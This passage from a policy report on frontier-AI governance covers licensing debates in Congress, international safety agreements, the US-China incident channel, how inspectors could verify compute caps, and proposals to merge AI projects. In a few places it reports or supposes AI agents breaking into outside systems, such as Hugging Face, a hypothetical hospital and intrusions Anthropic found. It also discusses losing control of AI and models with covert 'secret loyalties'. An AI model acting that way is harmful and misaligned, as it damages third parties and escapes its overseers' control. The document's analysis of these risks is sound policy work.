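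Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, may replace him. She did not take part in the Thune talks and published her own framework in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes federal standards, independent audits, and continuous testing by government and outside experts. The framework does not settle how the standards would be enforced, so it could lead to a licensing law or only to penalties.

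Some Democrats want to go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

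The Democrats' new majorities are too small to pass such laws without Republican votes. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's June order called for avoiding "overly burdensome regulation", so a veto of a strict licensing law is quite possible.

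Congress is more likely to create a power to halt dangerous models than to require advance permission, because Republicans already co-sponsor the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January. That is optimistic because the bill is still in committee, but Lieu joins the House leadership in January and could then help to reintroduce it.

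### Objections and replies

Licensing can entrench the companies that are already ahead. An application that costs $20 million adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to that of a $100 million one. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing to apply for American approval of its first design. Few newcomers could afford that. Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts most small developers, and that the authority could base fees on revenue. These measures do less for a company that is about to catch up with the leaders, which is also the competitor the leaders fear most. The authority could publish waiting times and rejections by company size so that outsiders could see whether newcomers fare worse.

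Another worry is that officials won't understand what they are approving, and aviation offers strong evidence for it. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's certification, and its own staff did not fully understand a flight control system that could push the plane's nose down. After a crash killed 189 people in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the planes three days later, after most other countries had.

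One reply is to pay for better regulators. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and its reviews have become much faster. An AI authority could charge similar fees and bring in outside specialists for particular tests. An aide to Cantwell's committee suggested using national security experts to test whether models can help with weapons, and independent evaluators to test whether agents deceive their operators. An authority that never asks for more evidence or rejects an application probably lacks either expertise or independence.

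Reviews also cause delay. A developer that released four models a year would wait a total of 360 days if each review took 90 days, or 120 days if each took 30, although it could work on the next model in the meantime. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a stricter drug law passed after the thalidomide disaster had more than halved the number of new medicines and left patients worse off overall. Others thought that part of the fall had different causes, such as a shortage of promising research.

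Deadlines can limit the delay but create another risk. In a 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that medicines the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the researchers stood by their conclusion. An AI authority could start its review while the developer is still training the model, and publish how many approvals it grants in the final days before a deadline.

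Open-weight models are harder to regulate because an authority can't suspend copies that people have already downloaded. Officials could require approval before publication and set a higher standard, since that would be their only chance to block the model. That might leave outside researchers with fewer open models to examine. It also wouldn't stop Americans from downloading a model that a Chinese company had published. Even if American cloud companies couldn't host it, people could still run smaller models on their own machines.

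Developers might also move abroad or stop selling in countries with strict rules. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-reading models from the European Union because the rules there were too unpredictable. But a licence to sell applies wherever a company builds its product. A drug company that wants American customers can't avoid the FDA by moving its laboratories overseas. The same approach works for AI sold in a large market that would be expensive to leave, but not for a model that a company trains and uses elsewhere.

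## Agreeing norms and warnings between states

A licence works because a government can punish a company that ignores it. No authority has that power over both the United States and China, so each is bound only by what it accepts and can later withdraw. States can still make useful agreements, which the table lists from easiest to hardest.

| Agreement | What it requires | How a breach would show |
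|---|---|---|
| Common language | Shared definitions of terms such as "frontier model" and "serious incident" | Governments describe the same promise or event differently |
| Warnings of incidents | Staffed contact points, a list of events that call for a warning, and companies that tell their own government | A victim finds an intrusion before the country it came from mentions it |
| Shared testing methods | Instructions precise enough for two laboratories to get the same result | Another laboratory tests the same model and gets a different result |
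| Limits | A measurable ceiling or ban whose cost each side can accept | A model has abilities the ceiling should have ruled out, or an insider talks |
| Verification of limits | Access to chips, data centres and records | Chips go missing, inspectors are turned away, or records don't match |

### From Bletchley to the Paris call

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to work together on identifying the risks, but made no commitments that anyone could verify. The summit's most lasting contribution was helping states develop a common language for discussing the risks. It led to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the science led by the Canadian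 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from about 30 countries, including China.

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety plan by February 2025 defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

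Companies have a mixed record of keeping the Seoul commitments. METR counted twelve companies with published safety plans in 2025, all of them Seoul signatories, so eight of the twenty signatories had not kept the promise that was easiest to check, which was to publish a plan. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve. xAI published a draft on the day of the deadline, said it would finish within three months, and took about six. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

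The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to judge, because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable and can later change its mind. If a company has never held back a model, outsiders cannot tell whether its models were safe or its limit was too high.

The latest declaration is the Paris call for AI safety and security, from November 2026. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, six countries have backed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. So have ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also promised to disclose what frontier models can do and to develop common technical standards.

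The American and Chinese governments have not signed, and neither have Google and Meta. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, is not among the six countries either. BetaKit points out that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the commitments. The call improves on Bletchley in that outsiders could notice some breaches. If an Anthropic or OpenAI agent broke into a hospital in Finland and the hospital learned of it from a newspaper, the company would have failed to give an early warning.

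### Testing institutes and the United Nations

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and in November 2024 they held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

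The network's most useful work has been joint testing. In its first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Governments can't rely on each other's findings until someone has identified such differences. For instance, a model that looks harmless when an institute gives it one attempt at a hacking task can look dangerous when an institute in another country allows ten.

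Chinese and American testers could do something similar without joining a network or sharing secrets. Both can download an open-weight model, run an agreed test and compare their scores. This wouldn't work for Claude or GPT models unless the developers gave Chinese testers access, which the American government would be unlikely to allow.

The United Nations includes both countries but moves more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to write an annual report on AI, and set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The UN scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and it does not cover military AI. It could help countries agree on what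 the dangers are, but it has no way to warn anyone about an incident or check whether countries keep their promises.

### What the United States and China wrote down

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because the Chinese government saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations, while the American government saw them as a way to manage a technical risk.

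That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the new dialogue, and says the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry explained the plan on 19 May, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Expectations for the talks were low. In July the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that officials would begin with basic terms such as "frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

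Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and the presidents met in Washington later that week. The table separates what the governments then put in writing from what officials said aloud.

| Date | In writing | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | | Bessent: the two sides will discuss protocols and agree on the leading dangers |
| 25–26 September | Both governments: a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents | |
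| 10 November | Bessent's prepared speech: the two sides expect to exchange methods for testing models before release | |
| 19 November | Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting: more coordination against AI safety risks, and AI always under human control | |
| 20 November | | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump: the two countries will have "joint guardrails" |

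The September texts from the White House and the Chinese State Council are short and nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised one "in November 2026". Neither text limits what a developer may build or defines an incident.

The United States and China do not use the same name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI. The difference is harmless as long as each side knows what the other means, but a reader could take "super intelligence incidents" to cover only systems far beyond today's.

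Bessent's speech of 10 November went further than the September texts. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an American statement of what the talks might produce. Chinese agreement would matter a good deal, because each country already has some practice in testing before release that they could compare. A column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), also proposes that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system.

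Bessent told CNBC that, at the Shenzhen meeting, the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These promises differ, since a drone that picks its own target might break the first but not the second. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. The report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

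Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a press conference the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their contents or when the two sides would negotiate them. The remark was still a change for Trump, who had said in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Chinese officials may well have agreed to more in private than they published, but neither government can accuse the other of breaking a promise until both have written down the same one.

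### Whether the incident channel works

A warning channel is most valuable when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in Beijing, warns that when governments distrust each other, they could easily interpret a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. The attack on Hugging Face shows how this could happen, since the company did not know for days whose system had broken in. If the victim had been a Chinese power company and the attack had been traced to American servers, Chinese officials would have had reason to suspect the American government.

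To prevent that, the American government would first have to know about the incident. No federal law requires a developer to report one, and the Medicare case shows how slow a voluntary notice can be. An official would then need authority to admit the problem to a rival, and a way to reach someone in Beijing at any hour who could act on the warning. The warning would have to give the victim enough technical detail to shut the agents out, such as the addresses of the servers and the accounts the agents had used.

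The Chinese side would also have to believe the warning, since a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to blame it on a runaway agent. Technical evidence and a visible effort by the developer to stop the system would help, but the two sides would have little trust in a channel they had never used before a crisis. For this reason, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking. Earlier lines between the two countries have failed when that habit was missing. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

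There is no public evidence that the AI channel works yet. The governments agreed in September to establish it, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use. In November, Bessent still described it as being set up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

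Officials were supposed to work on this at the next round of the dialogue, on 27 November according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. The clearest sign of progress would be for the two governments to name the responsible office on each side and announce that the offices had exchanged a test message. They could do this without revealing any incident.

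Bessent and He also run the trade talks, and UDN reports that officials have prepared the AI dialogue within the same framework. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors who meet often, but it also exposes it to disputes unrelated to safety. The trade truce expires on 10 January, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, prompting China to threaten countermeasures. Governments could protect the dialogue by having technical staff run it and agreeing in writing to continue it during other disputes.

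### How inspectors could check a limit on training

States could limit many things, including the use of AI to improve AI, but a cap on the computation in a single training run would probably be the easiest to check. Large runs need many specialised chips in a few places, and those chips use a lot of electricity.

Two states could agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^27 operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used for training, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching the limit in 90 days would take roughly 320,000 of these chips, which would draw around 450 megawatts with cooling and other equipment, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach the limit.

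Inspectors would start by counting chips. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, so a state could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a data centre. Satellite images and electricity records would help reveal large undeclared sites.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, repeat small parts of the recorded training, and check that the results matched. If a state secretly used 5% of its declared chips for a banned run, a sample of 60 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip used for that run.

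The sample would not cover chips that inspectors don't know exist. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all in one place, 140,000 chips as fast as an H100 could perform 10^27 operations in about seven months. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, but the figure shows how complete the count would need to be. China also makes its own chips, so its factories would have to be open to inspection as well.

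More efficient training would also make the cap outdated, as it does a licensing threshold. At the pace Epoch AI estimated, the states would have to lower the cap to 10^26 operations after a little over two years, and about 32,000 chips could perform that many in 90 days. Each reduction brings more and smaller data centres within the rules, and smaller ones are easier to hide.

Engineers have built parts of this system, such as software that estimates a chip's location, but most of the rest is untested. No state is known to have let a rival's inspectors check what its AI chips are running. Nobody has shown that the fingerprints would withstand a government that had years to tamper with its own chips, or that inspectors could do the checks without learning commercial or military secrets. A developer might also disguise training as ordinary use of a model, especially during reinforcement learning,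 when the model spends much of its time producing answers.

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked for tools to verify such limits. The letter is separate from Amodei's essay of nearly the same name. Their request suggests that people who build these systems don't think the tools are ready. Governments could start developing them before agreeing on any limit, for example by testing fingerprints at a data centre in a friendly country and inviting specialists to try to cheat.

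### What nuclear inspectors catch and miss

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of checking a dangerous technology that also has peaceful uses. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's accounts, and install seals and cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of plutonium within a month if it is in a form that a state could quickly turn into a weapon.

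An AI agreement would need similar definitions. The 90-day run in the example above would end before a yearly inspection, so inspectors would have to visit every few weeks or leave monitoring equipment in place.

The main weakness of IAEA inspections was that they focused on material states had declared. Inspectors had regularly checked Iraq's declared material, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a site they had been visiting. Since 1997 many states have accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the original inspections.

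In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The country refused further inspections, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Verification had given other governments more than a decade's notice, but they failed to stop the weapons programme. The same could happen with AI, where governments might have only months' notice.

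The treaty also let the five states that had nuclear weapons when it was drafted keep them, and those states accept only the inspections they volunteer for, whereas a limit on frontier AI would have to bind the two leading states. The closer precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile factories. That treaty covered large objects that inspectors could count, and it took years to negotiate.

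The nuclear record on warnings is more encouraging. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September, states had agreed on a convention requiring prompt notice of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. They managed this despite the Cold War because no country had much to gain from hiding a cloud its neighbours could measure. An AI agent leaves traces only in the computers it enters, and the owners may not notice them, so a government would find it easier to stay silent.

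### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how weak a limit can be when nobody checks it. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they created no inspectorate. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became the centre of an enormous secret weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it. Much of the truth came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and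 in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections it could not convincingly show this. A secret AI programme could provoke the same response. If American officials believed that China was ignoring a cap on training, they would have a reason to ignore it themselves, even if they were wrong.

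States later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Both complaints could apply to AI. But a small laboratory can make a pathogen with ordinary equipment, while training a frontier model still takes hundreds of megawatts, which makes AI closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, at least for now.

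The convention may still have done some good, because it made biological weapons shameful and gave honest governments a reason not to develop them. An unverified limit on AI might similarly restrain states that had little desire to cross it, but it would be a poor guarantee against a state that wanted to. It would also make insiders more important, since an engineer could report a secret training run as Pasechnik reported the Soviet weapons programme.

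### Why neither government wants a slowdown

The American government's main reason is its lead over China. Trump has dismissed warnings of catastrophe and says the country must stay ahead. At his press conference on 20 November he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes American companies' technological lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he has also said the companies are free to slow down on their own. That is true, but a company that slows down has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

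China's government says it wants AI under human control, which is not the same as wanting less AI. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's September warnings "fearmongering" meant to preserve America's advantage. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), criticized the United States for calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. A slowdown starting now would leave China behind, and the chip restrictions would make it harder to catch up afterwards.

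Each government has therefore described calls for restraint as a trick to help the other. They can't both be right about who would gain, but either could lose from an agreement the other broke. Better verification would address the fear of cheating, but it wouldn't persuade China to accept second place or the United States to give up a lead it thinks it needs for its defence.

Narrower agreements avoid that problem because they leave the ranking unchanged. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends exchanges on testing, common terms, communication about incidents, and exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis. Another paper from the Center for International Security and Strategy likewise considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests agreeing on particular red lines instead.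 A crisis exercise would be a good first step because officials could hold one without waiting for a treaty and would quickly learn whether anyone answers the incident line.

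## Reducing the number of separate projects

Having fewer developers is the most direct response to separate development. Merging projects removes the rivalry between them, while other safeguards try to restrain rivals or help them communicate. But a merger also removes competitors who might notice and expose the remaining project's mistakes, and it concentrates power.

| Form | Who stops | What they get in return | Position in early December 2026 |
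|---|---|---|---|
| One developer stops and helps another | The developer that expects to lose | Whatever the two companies negotiate | A promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter, never used |
| Technology in exchange for restraint | The state that is behind | Some of the leader's technology | A theoretical proposal with a nuclear precedent |
| Single national project | All other frontier developers in the country | Jobs, contracts or compensation | No government is known to have ordered one |
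| International project | Members' own projects or, in the strictest version, everyone's | A say in decisions and a share of the benefits | Proposals only |

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). It was then a nonprofit laboratory with little to sell. In the charter, OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

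OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This fits the race model, in which a team that is equally happy to see a rival win has no reason to cut its precautions. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough, and it could lose much of its business if it decided that the rival was both. In a close contest, each company can also believe that it will finish first, so the promise might never apply.

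It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. In October 2025 it restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company must "publish" the charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) as a duty to adopt the charter. The wording doesn't clearly support so strong a reading, since a company can publish a promise without keeping it. The campaign accepts that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

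Altman's new principles for OpenAI, set out in April in *Our principles* (2026), leave out the promise to step aside for a rival. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but a company can collaborate with a rival without stepping aside for it. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) concludes that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It also quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring.

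Yet the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm the promise, and explain how it would carry it out, in its first annual report on its mission. OpenAI does not appear to have done so.

Almost the same people would have to weigh the promise for both OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether stepping aside would count as such an issue. The promise would be a more reliable safeguard if it were legally binding and an outsider decided when it applied. Rivals could make the same promise, though an agreement between them to stop competing would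 raise the antitrust problems described earlier.

### Trading technology for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which the leading state shares some of its technology and the trailing state gives up trying to build the most powerful kind of AI. This would give both sides a continuing reason to comply.

In one mathematical model of an AI race, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of leading to "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

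Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between the states stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both states go back to racing permanently. The bargain also reduces accidents, because only the leader tests new designs and the laggard receives ones that already work.

Whether the bargain works depends on how much ordinary advances, those short of transformative AI, are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing, with or without a deal. If they are worth a great deal, no deal will hold. Between these extremes, the bargain sometimes works only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, a state researching alone would need 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI. The bargain works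 there if the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind prefers to try to win, and if the laggard is three or more behind, the leader doesn't fear it enough to share.

Higher stakes can make this bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in the same example from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share, however large or small its lead, because losing would no longer hurt it enough.

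The leader could offer money instead of technology, but it would pull further ahead each year and eventually have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. In some cases in the model, however, only money works.

Perfect monitoring isn't always necessary for a deal between a leader and a laggard. A laggard that does secret research has to hide its discoveries, so it can't profit from them yet, and an accident could expose the research. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule. But the deal may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share, because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

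Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. States without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and won guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology before the United Nations approved the treaty in 1968. In the research they cite, states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

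In AI, the safe and dangerous technologies would be even harder to separate, because the methods that improve a coding assistant can also help build its successor. The model also leaves out third countries, and under its bargain the laggard must let the leader win the biggest prize. The United States restricts chip exports to China and is far from offering such a bargain.

### A single national project

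A government could instead put its leading companies' chips, researchers and unreleased models under one management and bar everyone else in the country from training frontier models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* and expected the United States to have one by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a technology this powerful needed a command structure like the one for nuclear weapons. He also thought that a secure American lead would leave time to work on safety.

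A government might also merge projects to develop AI faster. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by a group that studies advanced AI, disagrees with Aschenbrenner. It argues that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain. It also disputes the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs will push developers out, but a second project can still pay for itself if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train.

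### An international project

States considered a similar idea for atomic energy in 1946. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

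The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs before arranging controls. It also refused to give up its veto, since most UN members were friendlier to the United States. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which Soviet scientists tested in August 1949, so better terms might not have changed the result. An international AI project would face the same dispute over who gives something up first. The leader would want controls before it surrendered its lead, and the others would fear opening their laboratories and then being left behind.

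Many recent proposals instead take as their model CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Its members pay according to their national income, have one vote each, and publish the results. People use "CERN for AI" to mean different things, including a shared computing centre for university researchers. The European Commission made the comparison in February 2025, when it announced funding for large computing centres. A laboratory of this kind could do useful safety research, but it would increase the number of projects unless its members closed their own.

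MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would go much further. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would be highly secure, focus on safety, and share the benefits among its members. Those members would ban all other advanced AI development, so MAGIC would depend on the same unproven verification methods as a limit on training.

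Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. The note is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought describes as work in progress that it does not plan to continue. According to the introduction, the note's author tentatively thinks that an international project is feasible and desirable. This view is compatible with Forethought's doubts about a single Western project if involving several governments would make it harder for any one leader to seize control.

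### A weaker race or more concentrated power

Merging American developers would remove much of the competitive pressure between them. Some pressure would remain, because teams inside a project can race each other too. Forethought adds that regulation could partly reduce the pressure between developers without a merger.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead, and a longer lead would make it safer to pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, leaving two large competitors. In Polborn's model, under some conditions, competitors are most reckless when there are two of them. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project, though some supporters of merging would consider the slowdown its main benefit.

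Another argument for merging is that each extra project adds a chance of catastrophe. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of losing control of a system and causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 41%. A merged project could be four times as dangerous as each of the five, and the total risk would still be slightly lower, at 40%. The advantage shrinks if the five would have made the same mistakes.

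One argument against merging projects is that the leaders of a single project could abuse their power. They could keep the best models for themselves, because no competitor would force them to sell access. They could also train models to covertly serve one person or group (known as "secret loyalties"), and few outsiders would have the skills to notice. A government that ran the project would control both the army and the most powerful AI. Forethought warns that, in the worst case, a small group could take power permanently.

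A law could limit what the project may do, but the project might become powerful enough to ignore it. Forethought has not seen a convincing plan for dealing with this. Its authors also say they put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks losing control of AI is much more likely could accept all their arguments about power and still favour a merger.

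### Better security or a single point of failure

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection against spies. But it would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and it might employ as many people in as many buildings as the separate companies did. Forethought expects a merger to do more to keep models away from less capable thieves than from China.

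The original Manhattan Project was a single, secret, heavily guarded programme, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the bomb. A spy at one of today's American AI companies could steal that company's model, but a spy with wide access to a merged project could steal all the companies' best work at once.

Mistakes can also spread further when everyone shares the same systems, as the four developers that used Irregular found. A merged project might use a single testing system, monitoring system and set of safety methods for everything it built.

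### A single overseer or no rival to expose mistakes

The head of a merged project could order every team to stop a dangerous kind of test on the same day. No one can now give that order to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together. But the person in charge might dismiss the danger, and no independent company would be running comparable tests. Anthropic discovered its own break-ins in July because a competitor's public announcement prompted it to look.

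A merged project could keep some of the benefit of separate projects by having two teams check each other's work. In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor, and the two laboratories now review each other's work. Two AI teams would need different methods and separate managers, or they would probably miss the same faults.

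### How a merged project can still be separate inside

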